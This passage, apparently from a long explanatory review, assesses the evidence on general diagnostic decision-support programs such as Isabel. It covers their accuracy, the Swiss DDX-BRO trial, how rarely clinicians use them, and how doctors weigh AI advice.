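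One of the forum cases that Fritz and colleagues used shows the appeal of these systems. A patient with a metal dental prosthesis had a metallic taste in the mouth, back pain and inflamed gums. Eleven doctors discussed the case, but no clear majority agreed on a diagnosis. Their suggestions included a thyroid disease and side effects of two drugs. Isabel listed mercury poisoning first. Nobody knows whether that was right, but it was worth considering and costs little to check.

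The defence also rests on unequal stakes, since dismissing a silly suggestion takes a second or two, while missing necrotising fasciitis, as Isabel Maude's doctors did, can kill. In the paediatric study, doctors saw about 1,040 suggestions across the 104 cases, or 80 for each workup they repaired and about 350 for each of the three children whose eventual discharge diagnosis they added because of Isabel. Reading that many suggestions is worthwhile if the missing disease is meningitis, but less so if it is a viral infection that will clear up by itself. Isabel's co-founder was one of the researchers, which is a reason to treat the benefit with some caution.

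This defence overlooks the work that false leads can create. Absurd ones are easy to dismiss, but a careful doctor may feel obliged to rule out those that are plausible and frightening. Fritz and colleagues entered into Isabel the case of a military veteran with headaches, chest pain, nausea, weight loss and trouble thinking clearly, whose diagnosis was post-traumatic stress. Isabel's suggestions included lung cancer, a tear in the aorta, bleeding inside the skull and cirrhosis. The researchers still thought the output useful for excluding physical disease, and perhaps it was, but excluding all of those conditions would take several scans.

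Whether to pursue a suggested diagnosis depends on its probability. If a disease has a 1 in 500 chance of being present, testing for it makes sense when missing it would be more than 500 times as bad as doing the test. A cheap blood test for a fatal but treatable disease easily meets that standard, while an invasive procedure for a slow, mild disease does not. A broad list is therefore much safer when the user can estimate these probabilities. Students and junior doctors have the most to gain from reminders but are the least able to make such estimates.

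### Filters, ranking and red flags

Developers have tried to keep the lists broad while making them easier to read. Isabel Healthcare says its system, Isabel, filters diseases by age, sex and region and marks each one with a coloured bar showing its likelihood. A red flag marks "don't miss" diseases that could cause severe harm without quick treatment. Users can sort the list by speciality or group the flagged diseases. A separate feature lists possible drug causes.

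Isabel's ranking is somewhat informative. In Bonn, 25 of the 432 top-ten suggestions it graded "more likely" matched the specialists' proposals (5.8%), compared with 13 of the 484 graded "likely" (2.7%). But about 94% of the "more likely" suggestions matched nothing the specialists had proposed, so a doctor who took the label literally would be badly misled. The likelihood bar shows how well the terms match, not how probable the disease is. The company claims that the correct disease is in the top ten with 96% accuracy, far above the 61% in the German test.

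In 2006 Isabel still grouped its suggestions by body system, with all the heart diseases together, rather than ranking them by likelihood. Riches and colleagues write that most of these programs could not rank diagnoses at all. That is hard to reconcile with the 1994 comparison, in which all four programs produced ranked lists. Riches and colleagues recommend that developers of unranked programs at least offer probabilities based on the patient's characteristics.

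Unlike ranking, red flags draw attention to a disease because it is dangerous, even if it is improbable. They help prevent the most serious omissions, but they also push the doctor towards the diseases that are most expensive to rule out. If two or three diseases on a list of 40 are flagged, the doctor can think about each of them, but with 15 the flags no longer help much.

### Patients with little or nothing wrong

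Specificity counted by patient would matter more to a general practitioner. This is the proportion of patients with nothing serious for whom the program suggests nothing serious. If a program included a brain tumour in its list for every one of 1,000 people with ordinary tension headaches, its specificity by this measure would be zero, although its specificity counted by disease could still be 98.5%.

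No study of a general diagnostic system appears to have measured false alarms in healthy people. Riches and colleagues did not look for them, and accepted only cases with diagnostic uncertainty. Researchers also tend to exclude the most relevant patients. Marcin and colleagues left out emergency patients whose final diagnosis was only a symptom or an abnormal result, because they did not expect Isabel to suggest anything so unspecific. That is reasonable when testing whether a system lists the correct diagnosis, but these are often people in whom doctors found no particular disease. In Bonn, Isabel made more than ten suggestions for every patient, so it seems unlikely to return an empty list for someone who is well.

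The paediatric study comes closest to testing a system on patients with minor illness. Viral infection was the most common discharge diagnosis, other children had complaints such as constipation, and 46 of the 104 went home after their first assessment. But doctors consulted Isabel only when they felt unsure, so even these children were not typical of those with minor illness.

More than 60% of the patients in DDX-BRO went home from the emergency department. Within a week, 10% of those in the Isabel periods had sought unscheduled care, compared with 7% of the others, but by two weeks the figures were 12% and 11%. The difference at one week was one of many secondary results and may well be due to chance. It could also mean that some patients left more worried, but the trial was not designed to test this.

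## Do doctors and patients do better when a system is used?

Doctors working on written cases put the correct diagnosis on their own list in about six or seven more cases out of 100 after they consult a general diagnostic system. Nobody has yet shown in a randomised trial that patients benefit. In DDX-BRO, the Swiss trial of Isabel, 18% of patients had a sign of a diagnostic problem whether or not their doctor used the program, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

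### Experiments on written cases

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) tested Iliad and QMR on 216 people at three American academic medical centres that had no part in developing either program. The participants were equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and final-year medical students. Each person worked through nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they ranked their diagnoses first unaided and then again after using one of the programs.

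Participants had the correct diagnosis on 39.5% of their lists before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards, a net gain of 5.9 percentage points. They added the correct diagnosis 232 times (12%) and dropped it 117 times (6%).

No comparison group reconsidered the cases without a program, so the programs may not have caused all the gains and losses. Students improved more than residents and faculty. QMR raised the quality of the lists by 0.45 of a standard deviation and Iliad by only 0.20, even though Iliad covered 920 diseases and QMR 623.

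The quality of a system's output affects how much doctors gain from using it. In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) gave 108 doctors, mostly internists and family physicians, QMR and written cases from a set of 24. They chose cases that varied in difficulty and in how good QMR's information was likely to be. The doctors did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR's information was likely to be better, and they were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it.

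The doctors could also use a helpful suggestion when it was surrounded by irrelevant ones, which is mildly reassuring given the length of QMR's lists. But Berner and colleagues measured performance only after the doctors had used the program, and the doctors might have solved some of the cases that suited QMR without its help. In a related paper, *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, Berner, Maisiak and colleagues note that doctors sometimes ignore a program's good advice and sometimes are misled by it.

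Ada, a symptom checker, gave medical students little help when its own answer was poor. *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system* reports a randomised test in which 102 students worked on three written cases of rheumatic disease with or without Ada. In the third case, Ada ranked the correct diagnosis first only 4% of the time. Of the students who used it, 20% put the correct diagnosis first, compared with 35% of those who worked without it. Students with Ada did better on the first case, but overall there was no significant benefit. The test had only three cases, so little more can be concluded from it.

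### Isabel's effect on lists, errors and tests

The Isabel experiment with 76 students and paediatricians, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, used a stricter test than whether participants listed the correct diagnosis. Participants made an "omission error" if they left out any diagnosis that the expert panel thought essential for safe care, even an unlikely one. In one case, the panel wanted both a common cold and meningitis or encephalitis on the list. One participant did not list both, and he made no changes after Isabel suggested the missing infection.

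Each participant had 12 cases. The 52 people who finished them all left out something essential in an average of 5.5 cases before seeing Isabel's suggestions and 5.0 afterwards. Consultants made more of these omission errors (5.1 before using Isabel) than senior house officers, who are much more junior (4.4). The consultants tended to write short lists that contained the most likely diagnosis but left out other important ones.

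The gain was larger by the more usual measure, the share of lists that included the most likely diagnosis. This share rose from 67.5% before participants consulted Isabel to 74.7% afterwards, and no one who had listed that diagnosis removed it. One possible reason for the contrast with Iliad and QMR is that participants in the Isabel study edited their existing list, while those in Friedman's study gave a new ordered list.

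But the share of lists with the correct diagnosis cannot fall if people only add to their lists. Participants' lists grew from an average of 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and the number that the experts judged irrelevant rose from 0.7 to 1.4. Students ended up with 2.2 irrelevant diagnoses per case and consultants with 0.7. The average quality score, which ran from 0 to 1 and rewarded lists for being focused as well as complete, rose only from 0.38 to 0.43. Nine of the 52 participants scored worse after using Isabel.

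Isabel's effect on tests was also mixed. Participants added an important test in 9.3% of attempts at a case but deleted one in 5.9%. The quality score for their test plans still rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.364.

This experiment deals better than most with the problem that doctors may improve just by rethinking a case. Participants could not reread the case once they saw the suggestions, and every important diagnosis they added was on Isabel's list. But people who had developed Isabel ran the study and recruited the doctors from its registered users. Of the 97 people who agreed to take part, 21 never started a case.

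### Does it help to consult the program early?

Doctors form their first ideas about a patient within moments, and those ideas affect which questions they ask next. A program might therefore help more if doctors use it before they settle on a diagnosis.

*Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021) tested this with Isabel on 190 people at six Canadian medical schools: 67 students, 62 residents and 61 practising doctors. Each diagnosed 16 written cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to use Isabel either as soon as they knew the patient's main complaint or after they had the full history and examination. Isabel lengthened their lists of possible diagnoses and made the correct diagnosis more likely to be on them, whether they used it early or late.

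*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, an experiment with 297 general practitioners, gives more support to early use. One group diagnosed nine simulated patients unaided. A second saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The third gave a diagnosis first and then saw which other diagnoses they could not yet rule out.

Early suggestions raised accuracy by six percentage points over the unaided group (odds ratio 1.31; 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). For late suggestions the odds ratio was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37), which is compatible with no effect (an odds ratio of 1). Because some doctors worked unaided throughout, this is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison of the same doctors. However, the suggestions appeared on the screen automatically, whereas most general systems give a list only after the doctor has entered the findings.

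Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, tested a system in conditions closer to real practice. They added early diagnostic suggestions to the electronic health record that GPs already used, and hired actors to play patients. Each of 34 GPs saw six actors with the ordinary record and, on another day, six different actors with the suggestions. The GPs diagnosed more accurately with the suggestions, with no measurable change in the tests they ordered, the length of the consultation or the patients' satisfaction. This is the most promising result for such a program in general practice, but because the patients were actors, the study could not measure whether the system improved patients' health.

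### How large is the pooled gain?

Riches and colleagues combined five experiments that compared people's diagnoses before and after they used a system, including Friedman's and the one with 76 Isabel users. The pooled improvement was 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21), where a standard deviation is a measure of how widely results are spread. The reviewers class an improvement of up to 0.2 as small and one of 0.7 or more as large.

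A standard formula converts this figure into an odds ratio for a yes-or-no result, such as whether the correct diagnosis is on the list:

odds ratio = e^(0.15 × π ÷ √3) ≈ 1.31

Suppose doctors list the correct diagnosis in 40 of 100 hard cases. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.31 gives odds of about 0.875, or 47 cases in 100. The two ends of the confidence interval give 44 and 49 cases.

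Seven more correct diagnoses in 100 hard cases would be valuable if the gain carried over to patient care. Riches and colleagues call the clinical significance uncertain, and there are good reasons to expect a smaller benefit in practice. Without an unaided comparison group, some of the gain may come from taking a second look at the case. A correct diagnosis that is fourth on a doctor's list also doesn't help the patient if nobody orders the test for it. Junior users tend to gain the most, so the average depends on how many students took part.

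### Real patients before the Swiss trial

In the English study of real children, *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, four consultants reviewed the records and decided which diagnoses a safe assessment had to include. By that standard, 47 of 104 assessments by junior doctors (45%) were "unsafe". The doctors corrected 13 of these after seeing Isabel's suggestions, leaving 34 (33%).

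Most of this improvement came from the more junior doctors. Unsafe assessments fell from 28 to 17 among senior house officers, and from 19 to 17 among registrars, who are further on in their training. The study had no control group, and the researchers did not examine whether the children recovered faster or came to less harm. They had calculated that they needed 180 cases but could get the medical records for only 104.

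The first large randomised trial of a general system in patients took place because the American Congress demanded it when the Department of Defense was considering a program called Problem-Knowledge Couplers for its new health information network. Apkon, Mattera and Lin (2005), in *A randomized outpatient trial of a decision-support information technology tool*, assigned 936 patients at two military practices to use of the program before a routine clinic visit and 966 to usual care. They checked how many of 24 recommended steps in care each patient had received, counting only the steps that applied to that patient.

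Quality of care did not differ significantly between the groups. According to Riches and colleagues, patients in the program group had more laboratory tests and used more resources overall. These results count against using the program for every clinic patient. They are weaker evidence about diagnosis, because many routine visits involve no diagnostic problem and the 24 steps covered care in general.

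Hautz and colleagues mention one other large trial, ELMO, which included 10,663 patients of 280 Belgian GPs. Diagnostic error, a secondary outcome, was no different with the software. But the software suggested laboratory tests rather than diagnoses, so the trial is only indirect evidence about general diagnostic systems.

The main evidence that such a system saves money is a 2010 study of DXplain by Elkin. Elkin compared diagnostically difficult admissions to an American hospital before and after its doctors got access to DXplain. The comparison covered 1,173 admissions from the six months before and 564 from the fourth to sixth months after. With DXplain available, the cost of service was $990 lower per admission and charges were $1,281 lower. Elkin estimated from this that the hospital could save more than $2 million a year on its general medicine services.

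The design is too weak to support that estimate. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the cost, such as the season, the mix of patients, the experience of the residents or another effort to save money. A randomised trial, or a second hospital without DXplain over the same months, would have helped rule out many of these explanations. The length of stay did not change, so the savings must have come from elsewhere, and lower spending does not show that doctors made better diagnoses. Riches and colleagues gave the study one of their best ratings for risk of bias, but they used a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which is not designed to detect the effects of other changes between the two periods.

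### How DDX-BRO worked

Hautz and colleagues set up DDX-BRO to give Isabel a good chance of success. They enrolled adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness, because these symptoms have many possible causes and no standard route to a diagnosis. They excluded patients who were in immediate danger, were pregnant or already had a likely diagnosis from another doctor. Nurses assessed 15,845 patients between June 2022 and June 2023 to find 1,218 who were eligible and willing to take part.

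The main analysis included 1,204 patients, 613 women and 591 men. (The paper's summary reverses the two figures.) Their median age was 53, and 63% had abdominal pain.

The four emergency departments were at Bern's university hospital, a large urban hospital and two community hospitals. The researchers randomised departments instead of individual patients, because a department has to install the program and train its staff. Each department had six alternating periods of about two months.

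During an Isabel period, a study nurse entered the patient's details and main symptom. The resident took the history, examined the patient, added whatever findings seemed relevant and received the list of suggestions. If the resident forgot, the nurse gave at least two reminders. The resident could then order any tests and search again as often as necessary. In both kinds of period, residents discussed every patient with a consultant before the patient left the department.

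After two weeks, staff who did not know which group a patient was in checked for death, unscheduled care, a changed diagnosis or unexpected intensive care. Any of these counted as a "diagnostic quality risk".

### What happened to the patients

| Outcome | With Isabel (559 patients) | Without Isabel (645 patients) | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnostic quality risk | 100 (18%) | 119 (18%) | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
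| Different diagnosis at two weeks | 41 (7%) | 60 (9%) | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unscheduled care within 3 days | 30 (5%) | 29 (4%) | 1.23 (0.72 to 2.09) |
| Unscheduled care within 7 days | 55 (10%) | 42 (7%) | 1.60 (1.05 to 2.45) |
| Unscheduled care within 14 days | 67 (12%) | 68 (11%) | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |
| Death within 14 days | 2 | 3 | Too few to compare |
| Unexpected intensive care | 0 | 1 | Too few to compare |

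An odds ratio below 1 favours Isabel. For the main outcome it was 0.96, very close to no effect, but the confidence interval is wide, from 0.71 to 1.30. If 18% of patients have a problem without Isabel, those limits mean that between about 14% and 23% would have one with it. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a fall or rise of three or four percentage points is still possible.

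Isabel did not make care more expensive. The median cost of the emergency visit was 884 Swiss francs with Isabel and 908 without. CT scans were done in 40% of patients with Isabel and 38% without. Serious adverse events occurred in 48 patients with Isabel and 46 without, and the investigators attributed none to the program.

Unscheduled care within seven days was the only outcome with a statistically significant difference in the main comparison, and it was worse with Isabel. The paper gives p-values for 15 secondary outcomes. If these outcomes were independent and Isabel affected none of them, at least one p-value would still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 about half the time.

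The timing of the visits also makes it less likely that Isabel harmed patients. Between the fourth and seventh days, 25 patients in the Isabel group sought unscheduled care for the first time, compared with 13 in the other group. In the second week, 12 in the Isabel group did so, compared with 26 in the other. Patients in the Isabel group seem to have come back sooner rather than more often, which may be better for a patient whose diagnosis was missed.

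In the University of Bern's February 2025 announcement of the result, *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, lead author Wolf Hautz says that AI-based diagnostic support has no measurable effect for emergency patients. That conclusion is too broad, because the trial tested one program in four departments. The trial paper is worded more carefully and includes the caveat that other kinds of support might have different effects.

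### The difference between women and men

Without Isabel, doctors later changed the diagnosis of 13% of the women and 6% of the men. With Isabel, they changed it for 7% of each. The odds ratio for a changed diagnosis with Isabel, compared with without it, was 0.52 for women (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 1.19 for men (0.56 to 2.54). The difference between these ratios was just significant (p = 0.045).

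Hautz and colleagues had planned this comparison but did not expect the result, and they treat it as a hypothesis for later studies. They suggest that women more often arrive with vague symptoms that are hard to diagnose. If so, a program that prompts doctors to consider more diagnoses could close a gap left by ordinary care. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

The main outcome was the share of patients with a diagnostic quality risk. Among women, it was 17% with Isabel and 22% without; among men, it was 19% with Isabel and 15% without. These results are a reason for caution, because neither difference was significant and the apparent harm to men was nearly as large as the apparent benefit to women.

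There is also no good evidence that Isabel treats men and women differently in a way that would explain this. *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* compared its rankings for the same four written cases with a man's details and with a woman's. When the patient had pressure in the chest, Isabel ranked heart attack first for the man and third for the woman. Without chest pressure, it did the reverse. For a clot in the lung, the rankings were the same for both sexes.

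### Why did Isabel make no measurable difference?

Residents in the trial could talk to a consultant, and Hautz and colleagues point out that two doctors diagnose more accurately than one. The consultant may have supplied many of the ideas that Isabel would otherwise have added. This would explain part of the result, but diagnosis could still have improved, since 9% of the patients in the control periods later received a different diagnosis. Consultant review is also normal in such departments, so if it made Isabel redundant in the trial, Isabel would be redundant in their everyday work too. In that case, researchers should test it on doctors who work alone. The simulation with GPs and actors gives some hope that it would help them.

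Another possible explanation is that doctors make errors in gathering information. A vignette supplies the findings, so doctors can only make mistakes of reasoning, which a list of possible diagnoses can help to correct. In an emergency department, a doctor may also never ask the important question or may miss a sign during the examination, and Isabel cannot use a finding that nobody enters.

The errors that Marx and colleagues found on Swiss wards only partly support this, because in most of those cases doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all. If emergency patients are similar, Isabel should have been able to help prevent many errors.

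The residents may have seen the list too late. Hautz and colleagues designed the trial for early use, citing the Canadian experiment as evidence that Isabel works better early than late, although according to the published summary of that experiment, the benefits persisted at either stage. But the Swiss residents consulted Isabel after the history and examination, as the Canadian "late" group did. The GPs who benefited from early suggestions saw them before asking any questions. The trial therefore does not show whether a list would help at the very start of a visit.

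Because doctors were required to use Isabel, they may also have consulted it only as a formality. They did not use it for 40 of the 559 patients in the periods when they were supposed to, and leaving those patients out did not change the result. Questionnaires and computer records suggest that the doctors mostly used the program as intended. But the computer records show only that a doctor ran a search, and a doctor who ran one to satisfy a study nurse may have given the list of diagnoses little thought. The German version of the program is less likely to explain the result, since Marcin and colleagues had found that it listed the correct diagnosis in most of their test cases.

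A simpler explanation is that the researchers expected too large an effect. They planned the trial to detect a fall in diagnostic quality risk from 12% to 7%, basing that five-point drop on the pooled experiments on doctors' lists of diagnoses. But doctors listing the correct diagnosis five points more often will not lower the risk of death, a return visit or a changed diagnosis by five points.

Earlier results allow a rough estimate of how much Isabel could reduce changes of diagnosis. In the control periods, 9.4% of patients later received a different diagnosis. In a small test of the German version, Isabel listed the final diagnosis for 47% of such patients. In 18 cases in the English paediatric study, Isabel listed an essential diagnosis that doctors had missed, and they adopted it in 13 (72%). Multiplying the three percentages gives a reduction of about 3.2 percentage points, which would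 lower the share of patients whose diagnosis changed from 9.4% to 6.2%.

The observed fall was two percentage points, from 9.4% to 7.4%. This could be chance, but it is also about what one would expect from a moderately effective program. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 6,000 of them, five times as many as DDX-BRO had, to detect a fall of that size reliably.

### How good was the outcome measure?

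More than half of the control patients with a diagnostic quality risk had needed unscheduled care. Patients with the right diagnosis may still come back because they are still in pain, and a list of diseases would not prevent that. The combined score could also hide opposing effects. With Isabel, fewer patients had a changed diagnosis but slightly more sought unscheduled care, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Neither was statistically reliable at two weeks, so the opposing effects may not be real.

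Some errors also occurred in patients with a negative score. The full review of 100 records found missed chances to diagnose in 54% of patients with a positive score and 4% of those with a negative one. Far more patients overall had a negative score, so about a quarter of all missed chances were probably in that group. That estimate is very uncertain because the 4% represents two patients.

Judging whether a diagnosis had really changed was difficult too. According to the trial report, two physicians assessed the diagnoses independently and in duplicate. But Marcin and colleagues, in their later analysis of the same data, explain that both physicians rated only the first 140 cases and divided the rest between them. On the 100 cases used to measure the physicians' agreement, kappa was only 0.4.

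The researchers assumed that diagnoses had not changed for the 303 patients who went home and had no further care on record. Some of these patients probably had the wrong diagnosis and got better anyway, so these errors were missed. The researchers also lost touch with more patients from the control periods (60) than from the Isabel periods (36), and generally counted them as having had no problem. This may have made the control group look slightly better than it was.

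The same doctors worked in both the Isabel and control periods, with no gap in between. According to the protocol, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the team expected no substantial carry-over. But if using Isabel taught some residents to think more broadly, their later patients in the control periods would have benefited too. Most of these weaknesses would make a real benefit harder to detect. They justify a larger trial with a more sensitive measure, but the result is still not evidence that Isabel works.

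### Was the final diagnosis on Isabel's list?

The protocol also included a count of how often Isabel's list contained the patient's day-14 diagnosis. The data should exist, because the trial's database automatically stored everything doctors entered and everything Isabel suggested. Hautz and colleagues left the count for a separate report.

That report does not seem to have been published. The 2026 paper by Marcin and colleagues uses the trial's data to test an automatic method of spotting changed diagnoses, but does not analyse Isabel's lists. A June 2026 copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah includes only the protocol and the main results as publications.

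The 41 patients in the Isabel periods whose diagnosis later changed would be the most informative. If Isabel had listed the later diagnosis for most of them, the doctors saw it but did not act on it, so the developers should work on how the program ranks and explains its suggestions. If Isabel had listed it for only a few, the problem was in the knowledge base, the matching or the findings the doctors entered, and a better display would have changed very little.

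## How often do clinicians choose to use a system, and why so seldom?

When clinicians are free to choose, they consult a general diagnostic system for very few of their patients. Emergency staff at Beaumont Hospital near Detroit used Isabel for about one patient in 500. Nearly all the publicly available usage figures are for Isabel, and most come from small studies in which researchers had trained the users or kept reminding them to use it.

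| Setting | Who had access | Use of Isabel |
|---|---|---|
| Four English children's units, 2002–03 | 80 junior doctors, for five months | Attempted in 8.6% of eligible assessments, completed in far fewer |
| Four English general practices, published 2013 | Their clinicians, for three months | 16 patients |
| One general practice in Greater Manchester, 2014–15 | 19 clinicians, for six months | 18 searches |
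| Emergency department near Detroit, 2020–21 | About 120 clinicians, for six months | 107 patients (0.2%) |

Burkett and Todd (2023), in *A Novel Use of an Electronic Differential Diagnosis Generator*, describe a launch that most hospitals would struggle to improve on. The Detroit department put a link to Isabel on every desktop computer, gave staff a phone version, showed them how to use it and emailed monthly reminders. Even so, clinicians used it for an average of less than one patient each over six months. Use was highest in the fifth month, so the novelty does not seem to have simply worn off. The study took place in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have left staff with little attention for a new program.

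Use was just as low in British general practice. In *The utility of an online diagnostic decision support system (Isabel)*, Henderson and Rubin ran focus groups to find out why clinicians did or did not use the program, but had only those 16 patients as evidence. The practice, in Manchester, had 18,000 patients, and a senior GP promoted Isabel at staff meetings. An early report on the study, *Differential diagnosis generators in UK primary medical care* by Alam, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues, counted 133 queries in the first month and 97 over the next three. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the final count of 18 searches in six months, but both counts are very low for a practice of that size.

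Demand was highest in the children's units. According to *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, junior doctors tried to open Isabel 595 times during 6,903 assessments (8.6%). They managed to enter a patient in only 177 cases (2.6% of assessments), largely because of trouble with computers and internet connections. The 8.6% is therefore the better measure of how often they wanted help, and it is more than 40 times the rate in Detroit. However, these were trainees in a study, and the 63 who managed to use Isabel did so only twice on average.

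### A figure of 7.9%, and what is missing

Riches and colleagues report that 7.9% of clinicians with open access to Isabel used it more than weekly. But in the original study, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, six of the 76 participants had used Isabel at least once a week before the experiment began, and 15 of the 76 were students. The other 70 participants had registered for the program but never used it. All 76 were interested enough to register and then to volunteer for a study, so the share among doctors in general was presumably much lower.

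Riches and colleagues also cite an experiment in which only 56% of the students assigned to use Isabel on a clinical problem did so. This suggests that reluctance to use these systems begins before doctors have busy clinics to run.

The number of people who register for a system can be a misleading measure of its use. More than 15,000 people signed up for Isabel between 2001 and 2003, when it was free, and they logged in more than 60,000 times in total, or about four times each. Only 10% used it more than ten times.

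No comparable figures for DXplain or GIDEON seem to be public. Massachusetts General Hospital's total of 33,000 people who had tried DXplain by 2005 has the same weakness as Isabel's 15,000. The companies and the hospital must know how many searches their subscribers run, and publishing those numbers would help show how often clinicians use the programs. For now, the evidence that they seldom do comes mainly from one product in Britain and the United States.

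### How users can like a program and not use it

Seven studies in the review by Riches and colleagues asked users how satisfied they were, and the answers were generally favourable. The reviewers warn of reporting bias and suggest that novelty may have raised satisfaction. At least one of the seven studies did not find high satisfaction. Doctors in the children's units rated Isabel from 0 (not useful) to 5 (extremely useful) after each search, and the average was 1.6 for managing the patient and 2.4 for education. The trial version may have lowered these scores, since it made doctors write down their own plans first and left out the reading material on each disease.

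Favourable ratings often come from a small and unusual group. In Detroit, 32 of 120 clinicians answered the survey, and only seven of them had used Isabel. Some American hospitals let doctors earn continuing-education credit for using Isabel if they filled in a form about how the search had affected their management of the patient. *The impact on users of a web based diagnosis decision support system* (Knight, 2010) analysed 660 of these forms from 16 months. The forms don't fairly represent doctors in general, because they came only from doctors who used the program, wanted the credit and had to describe an effect to get it.

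Clinicians who sincerely like a system may still seldom use it. A GP may think Isabel excellent for rare and baffling illnesses but see only two such patients a year. Clinicians in Manchester said much the same before they tried it, and afterwards some still thought it suited to teaching or complex cases. In the first ten forms they completed after a search, they reported seven times that Isabel had broadened their list of diagnoses, but only three times that it had affected which tests they ordered.

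Esmail, one of the GPs who ran the Manchester study, writes on the company's website that participants found Isabel useful and understood its value (*Using Isabel in a primary care setting*). But they were less enthusiastic in the final interviews. Several complained of improbable suggestions, and one reported forgetting about the program.

### Doctors often do not know when they need help

A doctor who opens a program only for difficult cases has to recognise which cases are difficult. Burkett and Todd cite a 2013 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, who found that doctors' confidence in their diagnoses had little to do with how hard the case was or whether they were right. If so, many doctors who are about to make a mistake feel no need to use the program.

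The Isabel experiment with 76 students and paediatricians also supports this. Before they saw any suggestions, participants left out an essential diagnosis in an average of 2.2 easy cases and 2.1 difficult ones. The missing diagnosis was not always the most likely one. Few doctors would think to consult a program about an easy case.

Using the program does not seem to teach doctors when it helps. In the children's units, the correlation between a doctor's rating of Isabel and the measured improvement in that doctor's list was only 0.28, so the ratings account for about 8% of the variation in benefit. Burkett and Todd add that emergency doctors rarely see their patients again and so may never learn of their errors. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it.

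Overconfidence is well measured, but its role in low use is an inference, because nobody seems to have recorded how confident doctors felt when they decided not to consult a program. When Burkett and Todd asked why clinicians had not used Isabel, the most common answers were that they forgot it was there, thought it would be of little use or found that it disrupted their work. These clinicians had received monthly reminders, and since people seldom forget a tool they feel they need, forgetting may not be entirely separate from overconfidence. It is easy to prevent, though, as when nurses prompted the doctors in DDX-BRO.

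### Danish doctors gave an AI prediction less weight

Doctors who look at advice do not always use it. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tested this with 372 Danish GPs in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*. Each GP read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the GP estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and then made a second estimate. Half of the GPs saw results from a dipstick, a quick urine test they use all the time, and the other half saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that drew on the patient's medical records.

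Both results had the same stated accuracy, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so the source of the result should make no difference to the estimated chance of infection. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients are infected. The test is positive in 40 infected patients and 20 uninfected ones, so a patient with a positive result has a 40 in 60 chance of infection, or 67%. It is negative in 10 infected patients and 30 uninfected ones, so a negative result lowers the chance from 50% to 25%.

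In fact it made a large one. GPs changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 10.9 after an AI result, which is 41% less. Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight the GPs gave to each kind of result. For a patient whose GP starts at 50%, those weights imply the following:

| | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
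|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 67% | 25% |
| GPs with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| GPs with the AI tool | 65% | 35% |

The GPs were close to the correct answer with the dipstick, but with the AI tool they gave too little weight to reassuring results in particular. They were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

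Much of the average difference came from GPs who ignored the AI. Of those who saw the AI's answer, 34.1% changed their estimate by less than three percentage points in most of their cases, compared with 6.7% of those who saw the dipstick. These GPs were no older than the rest and no less familiar with generative AI, but their clinics used less email and video. They more often commented that they distrusted the tool or could not see how it reached its answer.

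Some of this caution may be sensible. The GPs had years of experience with dipsticks, but they knew the AI tool's accuracy only as a number in a survey. They responded more strongly when Huang and colleagues stated a higher accuracy, so they took the number into account. But a doctor may suspect that a new product will do worse in practice than its makers say. The Swiss test of Isabel gives some support for this, since it found a lower success rate than the company claims.

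The AI in the experiment also differed from a general diagnostic system, since it answered yes or no about a single disease and the GPs saw its answer without asking for it. The experiment is strong evidence that doctors discount unfamiliar advice, but weaker evidence about why they do not seek it. The closest finding for general systems is that junior doctors in the children's units passed over five of the 18 missing diagnoses that Isabel showed them.

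A second part of the experiment points to the opposite danger, that doctors may count the same evidence twice. GPs saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, which made the dipstick result redundant, but they changed their estimates as much as GPs who believed the two results were independent. A doctor who sees the disease they suspect at the top of a general system's list could likewise mistake the list for an independent second opinion, although it is based on the doctor's own findings.

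### Patients' opinions and legal risk

Doctors may worry that using a diagnosis system will make them look less competent. AlphaGalileo's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which more than 1,200 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements said that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and people rated those doctors as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic.

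That effect has been measured only in people judging strangers from an advertisement. In the British simulation in which actors consulted GPs, diagnostic suggestions in the health record made no measurable difference to the actors' satisfaction. It is also unclear whether doctors avoid these programs because they fear patients' opinions. One GP in Manchester had a related worry, that a long list of possible diseases might frighten a patient who saw it, and so preferred to look at Isabel after the consultation.

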